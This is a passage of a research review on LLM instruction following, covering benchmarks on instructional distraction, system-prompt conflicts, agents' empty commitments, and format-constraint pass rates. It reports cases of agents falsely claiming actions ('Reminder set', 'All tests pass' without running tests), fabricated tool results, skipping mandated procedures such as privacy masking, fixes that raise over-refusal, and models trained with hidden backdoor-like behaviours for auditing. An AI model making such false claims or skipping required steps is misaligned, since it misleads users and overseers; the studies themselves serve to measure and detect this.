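This suggests that a tuned model can strongly favour a particular opening that has little effect on the quality of its solution. Opening with "Sure" is harmless in a maths explanation, but it breaks the constraint when the reply should contain only a number. The experiment doesn't establish where the preference came from, and the favoured token could be something other than an acceptance. A proper way to test whether accepting phrases in the training data cause the preference would be to train two copies of a model on the same dialogues, one with those phrases and one without.

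*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests other habits that may come from training data. Its instructions go against common conventions, for example by requiring code without comments. Such a test can show that a model follows a convention even when told not to, but not which training examples led to this behavior.

Preference tuning could have a similar effect, because it makes friendly openings more likely if the people or models comparing responses prefer a friendly tone. This is plausible but apparently untested for replies that only acknowledge the instruction. It also seems to explain "Sure! My number is 7" better than it explains "Sure, I can do that!", because a judge would presumably prefer the reply that contains a number.

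Finally, the model may treat an instruction it should follow as text to discuss. The restatement and the explanation in the first table look like this mistake. Researchers have tested the opposite mistake more thoroughly, where a model obeys text that it should only process.

### Obeying text that was only material

If a user asks for a French translation of "Reply with only a whole number from 1 to 10", the correct reply is that sentence in French. A model that replies "7" has followed the wrong instruction. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls this instructional distraction and introduces DIM-Bench, a benchmark for it.

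Each of its 2,000 prompts contains an instruction to rewrite, proofread, translate or change the style of a text that is itself a question or task, such as a maths problem or a request for code. The labels "Instruction:" and "Input:" separate the two parts. GPT-4o judged each reply by answering two or three yes/no questions, such as whether the text was in French and still in multiple-choice format. A reply had to meet every criterion to pass.

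The researchers tested six models, all from 2024 or earlier. The share of correct replies depended heavily on the text:

| Text to process | Average of six models, all four instructions | GPT-4o, translation only |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 73.8% | 96% |
| Request for code | 61.2% | 77% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning question | 49.3% | 72% |
| Multiple-choice question about social bias | 20.8% | 26% |
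| Passage followed by a question about it | 5.1% | 7% |

GPT-4o averages 47% across all 20 combinations, compared with 56% for the smaller GPT-4o mini and 16% for Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, the instruction was to proofread a request for a JavaScript function that reformats dates, but GPT-4o wrote the function instead.

Some of the failures may be less serious, because a translation that omits one of the answer options also counts as a failure. The very low scores for passages are harder to explain this way. Hwang and colleagues checked the failures by hand and found that most were attempts to answer the question. The lengths are consistent with this, since the inputs averaged over 700 tokens and most outputs had fewer than 200.

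The researchers also tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt, using Llama 3.1 70B and the translation task. Telling the model to treat any question in the text as text rather than solve it raised the score on passages from 0% to only 13%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 2%. Putting the instruction after the text reduced the score on requests for code from 82% to 8%.

Longer passages made the error more common. GPT-4o correctly translated 31% of the passages in the shortest set (362 tokens on average) and 2% in the longest (about 3,000). Hwang and colleagues suggest that the instruction becomes harder to follow as it gets farther from the final question. Distance is probably not the whole explanation, because Llama still translated only 8% of the passages correctly when the instruction came at the end, right beside the question.

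A model may also ignore an instruction because the input resembles a familiar task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests small models for this by giving each input twice, once with the usual instruction and once with a different objective. If the model gives the usual correct answer under the second instruction, it has done the familiar task instead of the one requested. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this failure because it would score the same answer as a success.

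### Noticing a conflict without resolving it

A model sometimes has good reason to discuss an instruction, such as when it contradicts another one. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with pairs of constraints that no reply could satisfy together. For example, the system message might require at least 10 sentences, while the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than 5. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, its models should follow the developer's instruction in the system message over the user's.

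The researchers combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of conflicting constraints on language, capital letters, word count, sentence count, required keywords and keyword frequency. They put each constraint of a pair in the system message in turn, which gave 1,200 prompts. They also used longer, more realistic versions of the prompts to test whether the results depended on the bare wording. A language model removed any remarks about the conflict from the replies, and programs then checked which constraint each reply satisfied.

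The six models are from the 2024 generation, so the results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Obeyed a constraint on its own | Obeyed the system message in a conflict | Named the conflict | Obeyed the system message after naming the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 10.1% | 15.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 16.4% | 20.3% | 30.7% |
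| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 29.9% | 2.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 45.8% | 2.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 40.8% | 12.0% | 47.9% |

The first column of results is for the short prompts. The second averages the results for short and long prompts over three ways of dividing the instructions between the two messages. The last two columns are for the simplest division, with one constraint in each message.

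The models could usually follow either constraint alone, so lack of ability doesn't explain their low scores when the two conflicted. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped, but even then the best result was 63.8%, for GPT-4o on the short prompts.

GPT-4o didn't reliably make the right choice when it named the conflict. Only 0.7% of those replies obeyed the user's constraint instead, but 51.4% satisfied neither constraint. Some of these may have discussed the conflict or asked which rule to follow without doing the task, while others may have tried to satisfy both constraints, for instance by mixing upper and lower case. Geng and colleagues don't separate the two kinds. Replies that named the conflict and satisfied neither constraint made up about 6% of GPT-4o's total, so replies that only discussed the conflict were probably uncommon. The 6% could miss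 a few of them, because a reply with nothing left after its remarks about the conflict are removed would still satisfy "less than 50 words".

The models responded more to familiar social cues than to the system message. In a further test, the researchers put both constraints in the user's message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern, or one to 90% of experts and the other to a minority. Among replies that satisfied exactly one constraint, GPT-4o mini followed the system message in 47.5% of cases, the CEO in 70.0% and the expert majority in 77.8%. For Qwen 7B, the figure was 14.4% with the system message and 65.8% with the expert majority. These models seem able to favour one instruction over another, but not to have learned well to favour the system message.

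### Describing a behaviour and performing it

An acknowledge-only reply describes or accepts a behaviour without performing it. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) separated describing a behaviour from performing it inside a model, though their purpose was to get models to describe their hidden behaviours in plain language so that an auditor could find out what the models had learned.

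The experiments mainly used versions of Qwen3-14B that had learned seven different behaviours. One switched to French whenever the prompt contained a certain marker, and another gave false answers to simple questions. These models could perform a behaviour without reporting it. When asked general questions about themselves, the models never correctly described the three behaviours involving lies, harmful advice or German nationalism.

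To get each model to describe its hidden behaviour, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The training pushed the model's internal activations towards the pattern associated with that behaviour. Used alone, this training could make the model perform the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by answering in French when it should have explained in English that it switches to French.

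To distinguish mentioning an instruction from enacting it, the researchers wrote 168 pairs of replies covering five languages, six formats and three personas. Both replies in a pair had the same system prompt, question and content, but one mentioned the language, format or persona in ordinary English and the other enacted it. The researchers averaged the difference between the activations for the two kinds of reply to get a direction from enacting to mentioning. During training, they added a penalty whenever the activations moved too far towards enacting.

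To test the method, the researchers asked 100 general questions five times each and counted a question as a success if any of the five replies described the behaviour. The success rate, averaged over the seven behaviours and a control model without one, was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method. Some replies performed the behaviour instead of describing it, but these and incoherent replies together made up less than 6% of the replies that failed to give a correct description. Wrong descriptions were much more common, at 29% of all replies, compared with 59% for the earlier method.

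The descriptions also depended on what the model had learned. The researchers repeated the procedure at five points while a model was learning to switch to French. At most 8% of the questions produced a correct description before the model had mostly acquired the habit, and more than half did afterwards.

These results support the idea that performing and describing are partly separate abilities, but they don't explain acknowledge-only replies. All of the enacting examples used another language, an unusual format or a persona, so the direction may partly measure how much a reply differs from plain English. Kutsyk and Zieliński also didn't test ordinary requests. A more direct test would compare a model's activations just before it writes "Sure, I can do that!" with those just before it writes "7".

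## Agents that promise or report actions they do not take

A model that only chats can fail by acknowledging a request instead of answering it. Similarly, an agent, a language model connected to tools such as a calendar or a file editor, can write that it will set a reminder or that it has run the tests without taking any action. This failure can have worse consequences, and the user may not find out until the reminder fails to arrive.

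### The tool loop

The model doesn't run tools itself. A program around it does this in a loop:

1. The program sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes.
2. The model writes a message containing text, a tool call or both. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. If the message contains a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and goes back to step 2.
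4. If the message contains no tool call, the program usually treats it as the final reply. It shows the text to the user and does nothing more until the user writes again.

Suppose a user asks for a reminder to pay the rent at 9 tomorrow, and the model has a tool called create_reminder. These are some possible messages:

| Text | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I'll do that now. | create_reminder | The program creates the reminder, and the model can then confirm it |
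| I'll do that now. | None | The turn ends without a reminder |
| Done! Your reminder is set. | None | The turn ends without a reminder, but the user thinks there is one |

If an agent writes "I'll do that now", the message is harmless when it includes a tool call but ends the task when it doesn't. The program checks only for a tool call, so it can't distinguish a finished task from one that the model has just announced. It then waits for the user's next message while the user is still expecting the agent to act.

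### Empty commitments

*Empty Commitments* defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn when nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out that promise. The runtime is the software that determines when the model runs. An empty commitment is already impossible to keep when the model makes it, so a checker can detect it from the reply and a description of the agent's abilities alone.

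An agent may be unable to keep a promise for several reasons. It may lack the ability, as when it offers to email a summary but has no email tool. It may not be running when the action is due, as when an agent without a scheduler says "I'll remind you tomorrow." Or the promise may depend on someone the agent can't contact, as when it says "A colleague will call you back."

The researchers also count two related failures. In a false action claim, the agent says it has completed an action, such as "Reminder set," when no tool call performed it. An unanchored promise is one the agent could keep but didn't make the necessary tool call for. Promises that depend on the user's next message, such as "Once you send the file, I'll review it," don't count, because the agent will run again when that message arrives.

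The benchmark has 293 requests that invite this kind of promise: 93 for reminders or follow-ups, and 50 each for watching for an event, arranging a callback, delivering something later and remembering something for the next conversation. The researchers searched two large collections of chatbot conversations for examples, but none passed their review. They took 140 requests from voice-assistant commands and customer-support messages, and wrote the other 153 from templates.

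They tested four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters in five setups. The failure rates below are for a general assistant that was told nothing about its runtime:

| Setup | Tools | Replies that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| Scheduler | Basic tools, scheduled tasks and reminders | 14.8% |
| Memory | Basic tools and notes that last between conversations | 28.8% |
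| Tickets | Basic tools and ways to pass a request to staff | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2% of replies promised an action the model could not take, and another 8.7% falsely claimed that it had taken one. In 41.2% of replies, the model declined the request or explained how the user could do it.

The overall rate of 45.9% depends heavily on the mix of requests, so it is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would meet the problem. Without tools, 82.0% of replies to requests to remember something for next time failed, compared with 18.8% for requests to watch for an event. These figures also include tests in which the model played a customer-support agent. Replies failed in 51.7% of cases for requests from templates, 26.2% for voice commands and 12.0% for support messages.

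The scheduler helped most, probably in part because it made 193 of the 293 requests possible. But the model didn't always use the tools it had. With the scheduler, it failed to make the call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, excluding replies that mainly asked for a missing detail such as the time. With the memory tool, it claimed in 10.4% of replies to have saved something without calling the tool.

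### How reliable is the checker?

The checker first uses GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the promises from a reply, without telling it which tools the agent had. Fixed rules then determine whether the agent could keep each promise and whether it made the necessary tool call, with GPT-6.1 Sol deciding only the unclear cases. Finally, GPT-6.1 Sol answers five yes/no questions about the reply, such as whether the agent declines the request or claims to have completed an action.

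Two people labelled 300 replies, including 100 that they both labelled. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.94 between the two people and 0.70 between the checker and the people. The checker gave the same outcome as the people 77% of the time.

The checker found 92% of the failures that people had marked, but people judged that 31% of the replies it flagged weren't failures. Its typical mistake was to treat an honest refusal or a clarifying question as an empty commitment. Even if all these disagreements were false alarms and the checker had missed no failures, the failure rate without tools would be at least 31.5%. So the problem is real in these small models, though the exact rate is uncertain.

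### Does the problem disappear in stronger models?

Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies. It made no false action claims in 5,860 replies across all conditions. With a scheduler, it made a suitable call in 34.8% of replies and often asked for details before acting.

The researchers warn that GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. It also ran at a different temperature and with a little reasoning, while the smaller models had thinking mode off, so the researchers report its results separately. The difference is large enough that GPT-6.1 Sol is probably better at this, but the comparison between small and large models isn't controlled.

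The researchers also conclude that every model still makes some promises without the necessary call. The evidence for this is weak for GPT-6.1 Sol. With a scheduler, only 1.2% of its promises lacked the call, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 4%.

Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, found much higher rates when the model's role suggested powers it didn't have. The system message made the model an assistant at a place such as a water park, bar or restaurant, but didn't describe its limits. A user then described an incident, or several people argued about it in front of the assistant. Lee counted replies in which the model claimed or offered to do something it couldn't, such as calling the police. In one reply, a model playing a flight attendant's assistant offered to "gently fan your arm with my hand".

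Lee ran each scene 100 times per model. The results for four commercial models from mid-2026 included:

| Model | Bar injury, one speaker | Bar injury, several speakers | Restaurant dispute, several speakers | Partner violence, several speakers (two scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 10%, 2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 100% | 100% | 40%, 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0% | 61% | 100% | 0%, 0% |
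| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 98% | 97% | 0%, 0% |

Severity can't explain this pattern, because nobody was hurt in the restaurant dispute and one of the partner-violence scenes involved a blade. Lee suggests that safety training has taught models what to say about partner violence, such as referring people to a crisis line, but not what to say about a quarrel over a table. This fits the results, but Lee couldn't inspect the training data.

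These rates aren't comparable with the 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Lee counted offers such as "do you want me to call the staff?", which *Empty Commitments* excludes. Each scene also had only one wording, and the versions with several speakers included an extra instruction about response format. Still, a low rate on simple reminder requests doesn't show that a model will describe its abilities accurately in every role.

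### Three fixes and their costs

An agent can avoid every empty promise by refusing everything, so the researchers behind *Empty Commitments* also measured over-refusal. This is the share of requests that the agent could have carried out but declined. They tested three fixes:

- **Stated facts** are a short paragraph in the system message about the runtime, for example that the agent runs only when the user writes.
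- **A capability card** adds instructions. It names the tool needed for a later action and forbids the agent from promising anything it hasn't scheduled.
- **Check and rewrite** runs the checker on the finished reply. If the checker flags a failure, the same model rewrites the reply to remove the false promise or claim.

The table shows the changes in percentage points for the four smaller models:

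| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A card stating the facts, including that the agent can't act later, has almost no downside for an agent without tools and is worth adding. For agents with a scheduler, the card made no difference to failures, presumably because knowing that they can't act later doesn't lead them to call a tool now. It also more than doubled their over-refusal rate from 6.9%, with some models declining to set reminders that they could have set.

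Check and rewrite looks best in the table, but its measured gain is probably somewhat too large because the same checker chose the replies to rewrite and scored the results. The method also raised over-refusal by 5.0 points in the memory setup. It changes only the text and can't complete the task, so a user who asked for a reminder gets an honest reply but no reminder. A natural next step would be to return the flagged reply to the tool loop and ask the model to make the missing call, but the researchers didn't test this.

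### Fabricated compliance in real conversations

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could only read and write text. They looked for users who seemed to expect an ability the chatbot lacked, such as opening a web page or running code. They used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving Python code, reviewed the likely cases by hand, and found 450 such conversations.

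Sometimes the chatbot responded as if it had an ability it lacked, which O'Brien and colleagues call fabricated compliance. It told one user that it had set a reminder to call someone in two days. It gave others the "result" of running their code, or claimed to have reviewed a file on GitHub. In a chess-like game, it reported numbers supposedly from a random function, then, when questioned, called them "purely hypothetical examples".

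The researchers searched for explicit refusals, such as "I cannot", but didn't count the fabrications. They found refusals in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7%. The other 69.3% included fabrications, but also many conversations in which the chatbot gave a caveat, wrote a program for the user to run, or attempted a sum that it could do without a calculator.

Explicit refusals were most common when users wanted an image or another non-text output, at 62.9%, compared with 25.3% when they wanted internet access. One plausible reason is that text can pass for a summary of a web page but not for a picture. The researchers also raised the 62.9% figure by leaving out conversations in which the user seemed happy to receive code for drawing the image.

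Fabrication may also prolong the misunderstanding. People asked for web access from 144 internet addresses, and from 26 of these they asked again in another conversation. No address had repeat requests for images. Users may learn from a failure they can see, but O'Brien and colleagues note that disappointed users may simply have stopped using the chatbot.

*Empty Commitments* estimates roughly 0.4 empty commitments per 1,000 chatbot replies in the same collection. Its checker found 2.7 per 1,000, but people confirmed only 7 of the 49 they reviewed. Many of the others were promises inside a story or email the user had asked for. The failure was rare at the time mainly because people seldom asked a chatbot to do something later, and it would matter more for assistants that people routinely ask to follow up.

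### Agreeing to a procedure and ignoring it

An agent can also do the task while ignoring instructions about how to do it. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested this with 50 files that an agent was supposed to open one at a time, although it had a batch tool that could process them all at once.

Shin defines the compliance gap as the share of sessions in which the agent says it will follow the procedure minus the share in which the log of tool calls shows that it did. With the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and complied in none, for a gap of 100 percentage points. All six models, which date from 2024 and 2025, had 0% compliance across 60 sessions.

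It's unclear how far this 0% reflects disobedience. Shin summarises the default prompt as "check these files" and contrasts it with a version that said "do NOT batch read". If the default prompt didn't specify a method, the batch tool was a reasonable choice. But the models could hardly have agreed to a procedure that nobody had mentioned, so the instruction may have been elsewhere in the prompt.

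The explicit ban raised compliance to at least 90% in four models, but left Llama 3.3 70B at 10% and GPT-4o at 0%. In a separate experiment, one correction during the session produced compliance in all 30 sessions that used the default prompt.

Compliance also varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Required procedure | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| File reading | Open each file individually | 0% |
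| Privacy | Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Cross-reference | Read three sources individually, then compare them | 20% |
| Interleaved reporting | Report on each file before opening the next | 63% |
| Audit trail | Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin's explanation is that training rewards helpful, detailed text, which writing an audit trail produces and masking personal data doesn't. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure or vary the training reward, and the tasks differ in other ways. Recording a reason is also easy for a language model. Shin also argues that models skip the procedures most likely to be required by law, but includes audit trails among them, even though audit trails had the highest compliance.

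Removing the batch tool raised average compliance on file reading from 0% to 74.7% across three models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, while Llama reached only 24%. The first two could therefore read the files individually, but this doesn't show that they became more obedient, because removing the tool also removed the easiest way to disobey. Compliance was only 4% on the privacy task, which had no batch tool, so an available shortcut can't fully explain why the models disobeyed.

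Removing an unnecessary tool may well be more reliable than forbidding its use, but a developer can't do this when the agent needs the tool for other work.

### Is the gap inevitable?

Shin also presents two theorems. The first says that a compliance gap is inevitable when training rewards text without observing behaviour. Let y be the agent's text and b its behaviour. The theorem assumes that:

- the training reward R(y) depends only on the text;
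- the user's benefit U(b) depends only on the behaviour; and
- even for a model with the highest possible reward, the behaviour varies among sessions with the same text.

The first part of the proof is sound in outline. Suppose two models both write "I will read each file individually", but one does so and the other uses the batch tool. R gives them the same score because their text is the same, but the user prefers the one that reads the files individually. Training on R therefore does not favor that model.

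But a text-only reward gives the model no reason to skip files either. A model that reads every file also gets the highest reward, and its compliance gap is zero. The third assumption excludes this model by requiring that compliance vary. To get from equal rewards to a positive gap, the proof also assumes that training will lead the model to favour shortcuts. That may often be true, since shortcuts take fewer steps, but it doesn't follow from the other three assumptions. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a gap is possible and that a text-only reward won't correct it, but not that a gap is inevitable.

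The first assumption also doesn't hold for many current models. In RLVR, a program can reward what the agent did, for example by running tests on its code. Shin accepts that the theorem doesn't apply when the reward depends on the procedure. A reward for passing tests is an intermediate case. It depends on behaviour, but an agent that followed the user's procedure gets the same reward as one that reached the same result another way.

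### Is it undetectable from text?

The second theorem says that no person or model can detect the gap from text alone. It concerns the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict:

D = b − E[b | y]

Here E[b | y] is the average behaviour among sessions with text y. Let f(y) be any judgment based on the text, and let I measure how much information one quantity gives about another. By a standard result called the data processing inequality, analysing a text can't add information that it didn't contain:

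I(D; f(y)) ≤ I(D; y)

The theorem needs the left side to be zero, which follows if the right side is zero. Shin makes the right side zero by assuming that D is statistically independent of the text, so the main conclusion is very close to the assumption.

The assumption is also much stronger than it looks. Let b be 1 if the agent followed the procedure and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that agents followed it in 90% of sessions where the reply quotes every file, but in only 20% of sessions where the reply gives a general summary. With the first kind of reply, D is either 0.1 or −0.9. With the second, it is either 0.8 or −0.2. D clearly depends on the text, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a reader could make a good guess by looking for quotations. For a yes/no measure like this, the assumption holds only if the chance of compliance is the same whatever the reply says. (It also holds if the text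 always settles the matter, but the theorem excludes that case.)

A weaker conclusion follows without the assumption. If an agent could write the same reply whether or not it followed the procedure, nobody can be certain from the reply alone whether it did.

Shin's test with human readers is consistent with this weaker conclusion. Nine people read the text from 29 sessions and classified each as genuine, partial or false compliance. They agreed only slightly more often than chance, and their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 compliant sessions. Six language models did the same task and scored 40–53% on average, with a best score of 60%. Always answering "genuine" would have scored 52%. The replies were evidently hard to classify, but 29 sessions are too few to show that text never helps.

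### Plans and reports compared with the log

When an agent finishes a long task, the user often reads only its final summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. Most of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. A low figure is expected, because a useful summary has to leave out most actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so even if each claim matched a different action, the report would cover about 7%. The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists matched the logs poorly, with an average F1 score of 0.202, so a report can't replace the log for readers who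 need to know how the agent did the work.

The agents also stated plans, and on average 27.7% of the planned steps never happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether reports then describe the plan instead of the work. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then calculated:

Repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

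LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. A positive score means the report resembles the plan more than the log. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only read and edit the file. If it then reports editing the file and running the tests, the report shares two steps with the plan and one with the log, so the score is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

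The median score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But scores rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), which the researchers interpret as reports drifting back towards the plan.

Part of this correlation comes from the formula. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so any steps the report shares with the plan also appear in the log. The score then can't be positive. The positive scores among agents that departed furthest from their plans are better evidence, because those scores could also have been negative. They still don't show why the reports resembled the plans, or that the agents intended to mislead.

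In one case, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched through the test files but never run them. In another, the agent said it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no such command. In a third, it announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge code) that it hadn't created.

There is no reliable figure for how common such claims are. A language model, used alone or with simple matching rules, judged 35.3% of claims to have no support in the log. But when the researchers checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, agreement was poor (kappa 0.185). The model usually erred in the agent's favor, accepting 37 claims that the researchers rejected and rejecting only 7 that they accepted. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from the figure. They suggest that software for reviewing an agent's work should flag claims such as "all tests pass"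 when the log contains no action that could have verified them.

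## Which format constraints fail, and when

A model can complete a task but still get the format wrong, and how often it does depends heavily on the constraint. In recent tests, good models nearly always left out a forbidden word, but when told to use a word a set number of times, several of them did so in only about one in ten replies.

### From forbidden words to exact counts

The broadest comparison comes from Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, which introduces EvolIF, a benchmark of long simulated conversations. The user keeps adding, changing and dropping constraints, and programs check nine groups of them. These are the pass rates for ten models:

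| Constraint | Average | GPT-5 | Lowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out certain keywords | 88.9% | 99.2% | 79.9% |
| Use or avoid a punctuation mark | 83.0% | 94.7% | 66.5% |
| Begin with a given letter, word, emoji or quotation mark | 78.3% | 87.0% | 67.2% |
| End with one of these | 77.5% | 89.2% | 60.4% |
| Write an exact number of bullet points | 75.5% | 82.5% | 49.4% |
| Use JSON, HTML, XML, CSV or Markdown | 75.3% | 88.6% | 55.3% |
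| Keep to a length | 65.9% | 80.4% | 56.1% |
| Follow a rule about capital letters | 58.9% | 72.1% | 42.5% |
| Use a keyword an exact number of times | 35.6% | 90.7% | 9.3% |

Differences of a few points mean little here, because several constraints usually applied at once and some models' conversations lasted much longer than others'.

The average in the last row combines very different scores. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and MiniMax-M2 scored 90.7%, 80.6% and 66.9%, while the other seven models all scored below 30%. GPT-5 did worst on constraints involving capital letters, which include writing entirely in capitals or in lower case and reaching a minimum share of capitals.

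JSON constraints vary in difficulty. In MOSAIC, the business-writing benchmark, Purpura and colleagues measured at least 97% compliance for all seven models, but their JSON object had only one field, which the prompt spelled out. In the stricter test by Zhan and colleagues, average rates were below 21%.

Models fail more often at writing an exact number of characters, words or sentences than at keeping to a limit. Mao and Chen ranked the 35 constraint types in IFHierBench by their pass rate across seven models from 2025 and 2026. Writing an exact number of characters had the lowest pass rate, at 53.5%, followed by writing an exact number of words (67.3%), starting a certain paragraph with a given word (73.2%), using a value from a fixed list (75.6%) and writing an exact number of sentences (81.4%). GPT-5.5 scored 90.1% on exact character counts and 96.7% on exact word counts, while the much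 smaller Qwen 3.6 35B scored 24.1% and 47.8%.

Rules about individual words and sentences can be harder still. Pyatkin and colleagues scored the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model by constraint type after preference tuning. It passed 68.6% of IFEval's length constraints, but on IFBench it passed only 45.3% of the counting constraints, 13.3% of the sentence constraints and 7.0% of the word constraints. One of the word constraints requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The model is small and dates from 2024, and training on similar constraints raised all of these scores. The researchers don't report separate scores for ratios or copying, though they list copying from the prompt among the skills that models lacked.

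Larger models also struggle with this kind of rule. *LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,475 instructions in English and Chinese that each specify a place in the text, a comparison and a value. For example, one might require the last sentence of the second paragraph to contain exactly nine words. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70.2% under strict scoring and 49.8% on the instructions graded hard. Only five of the 31 models passed more than half of the instructions, and GPT-4.1 passed 34.9%.

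### Why counting is hard for a model that can't revise

A language model writes one token at a time and can't change a token it has already written. This matters very little for some constraints. To avoid a word, the model only has to choose something else whenever that word would come next. To begin with a certain phrase, it has to make the right choice once, at the start of the response, which is easy to recognise.

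Writing in capitals is just as simple for each word, but the model has to get every word right. If it capitalises each word correctly 99.9% of the time, a 400-word reply will be entirely correct only about 67% of the time (0.999⁴⁰⁰).

An exact count is hard to meet because the right choice of word depends on the rest of the text. To write a sentence of exactly 12 words, a model has to track how many words it has written and structure the sentence so that it can end at the twelfth. If the model reaches the eleventh word in the middle of a clause, no twelfth word will complete a good sentence. A ratio of questions to statements is harder to plan, since the number of questions needed depends on how many statements the reply will contain.

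Counting characters has a further difficulty because a word like "harbour" may reach the model as one or two tokens rather than seven letters. To count the letters, the model must have learned how each token is spelled.

Jia and colleagues give a similar explanation, that length, case and exact keyword counts all require the model to plan and keep track across the whole reply. Mao and Chen suggest that practice also matters. IFEval checks the number of words but not the exact number of characters, so developers have probably trained their models much less on character counts. Both explanations are plausible, and the pass rates can't distinguish them because counting characters is both harder and less practised.

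Thinking mode partly removes the restriction, since the model can write a draft, count the words and correct the draft before giving its final answer. The results are mostly consistent with this. The four best models in *LexInstructEval* were all OpenAI reasoning models, with scores from 64.6% to 70.2%. But thinking doesn't ensure that a model counts, or that it counts correctly. In EvolIF, the reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast and the thinking version of Seed 1.6 used a keyword the right number of times in only 9.3% and 11.2% of cases.

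### Ten constraints at 95% each

Meeting several constraints at once is harder than meeting any one of them, even if they don't affect each other. If a model meets each of n constraints with probability p, and the results are independent, it meets all of them with probability pⁿ. At 95% each, a model meets all of ten constraints about 60% of the time. With 80 constraints, it meets all of them only 1.7% of the time, although it still meets 76 on average.

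*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the number of instructions alone. It paired each of 216 writing tasks with one to ten instructions, keeping the task the same and avoiding incompatible combinations. As instructions were added, the share of replies that followed every instruction fell steadily in every model, and so did accuracy on individual instructions. A simple regression on the number of instructions, fitted to prompts with up to nine, predicted the results for ten with an average error of 3 percentage points. Here too, a language-model judge overstated compliance. With five instructions, GPT-4o as judge passed 81.5% of replies, while programs that checked the replies passed 57.4%.

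*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested many more rules at once, from 10 to 160 for a short essay. Five rules were the same every time: a range for the word count, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Each of the five models wrote 160 essays at each number of rules, and a program checked every rule.

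The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule. The two "if independent" columns are calculated from the results for 10 and 20 rules:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 40, if independent | 80 rules | 80, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 48% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 66% | 1.9% | 43% |
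| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 29% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 17% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 12% | 0.6% | 2% |

No model wrote a single fully compliant essay with 120 or 160 rules.

The calculation works because going from 10 to 20 rules adds only ten word rules. For Sonnet 5, this multiplied the score by 75.0/93.8, or about 0.80. If the rules were independent and equally hard at every length, each further ten would multiply the score by 0.80 again, giving 75.0% × 0.80² = 48% at 40 rules. The actual score was half that. Chance could explain the shortfall for Qwen 27B, but the shortfalls for the Claude and Gemini models are too large for that. Independence therefore doesn't hold, and multiplying the success rates for single constraints will overestimate the success rate for a long list.

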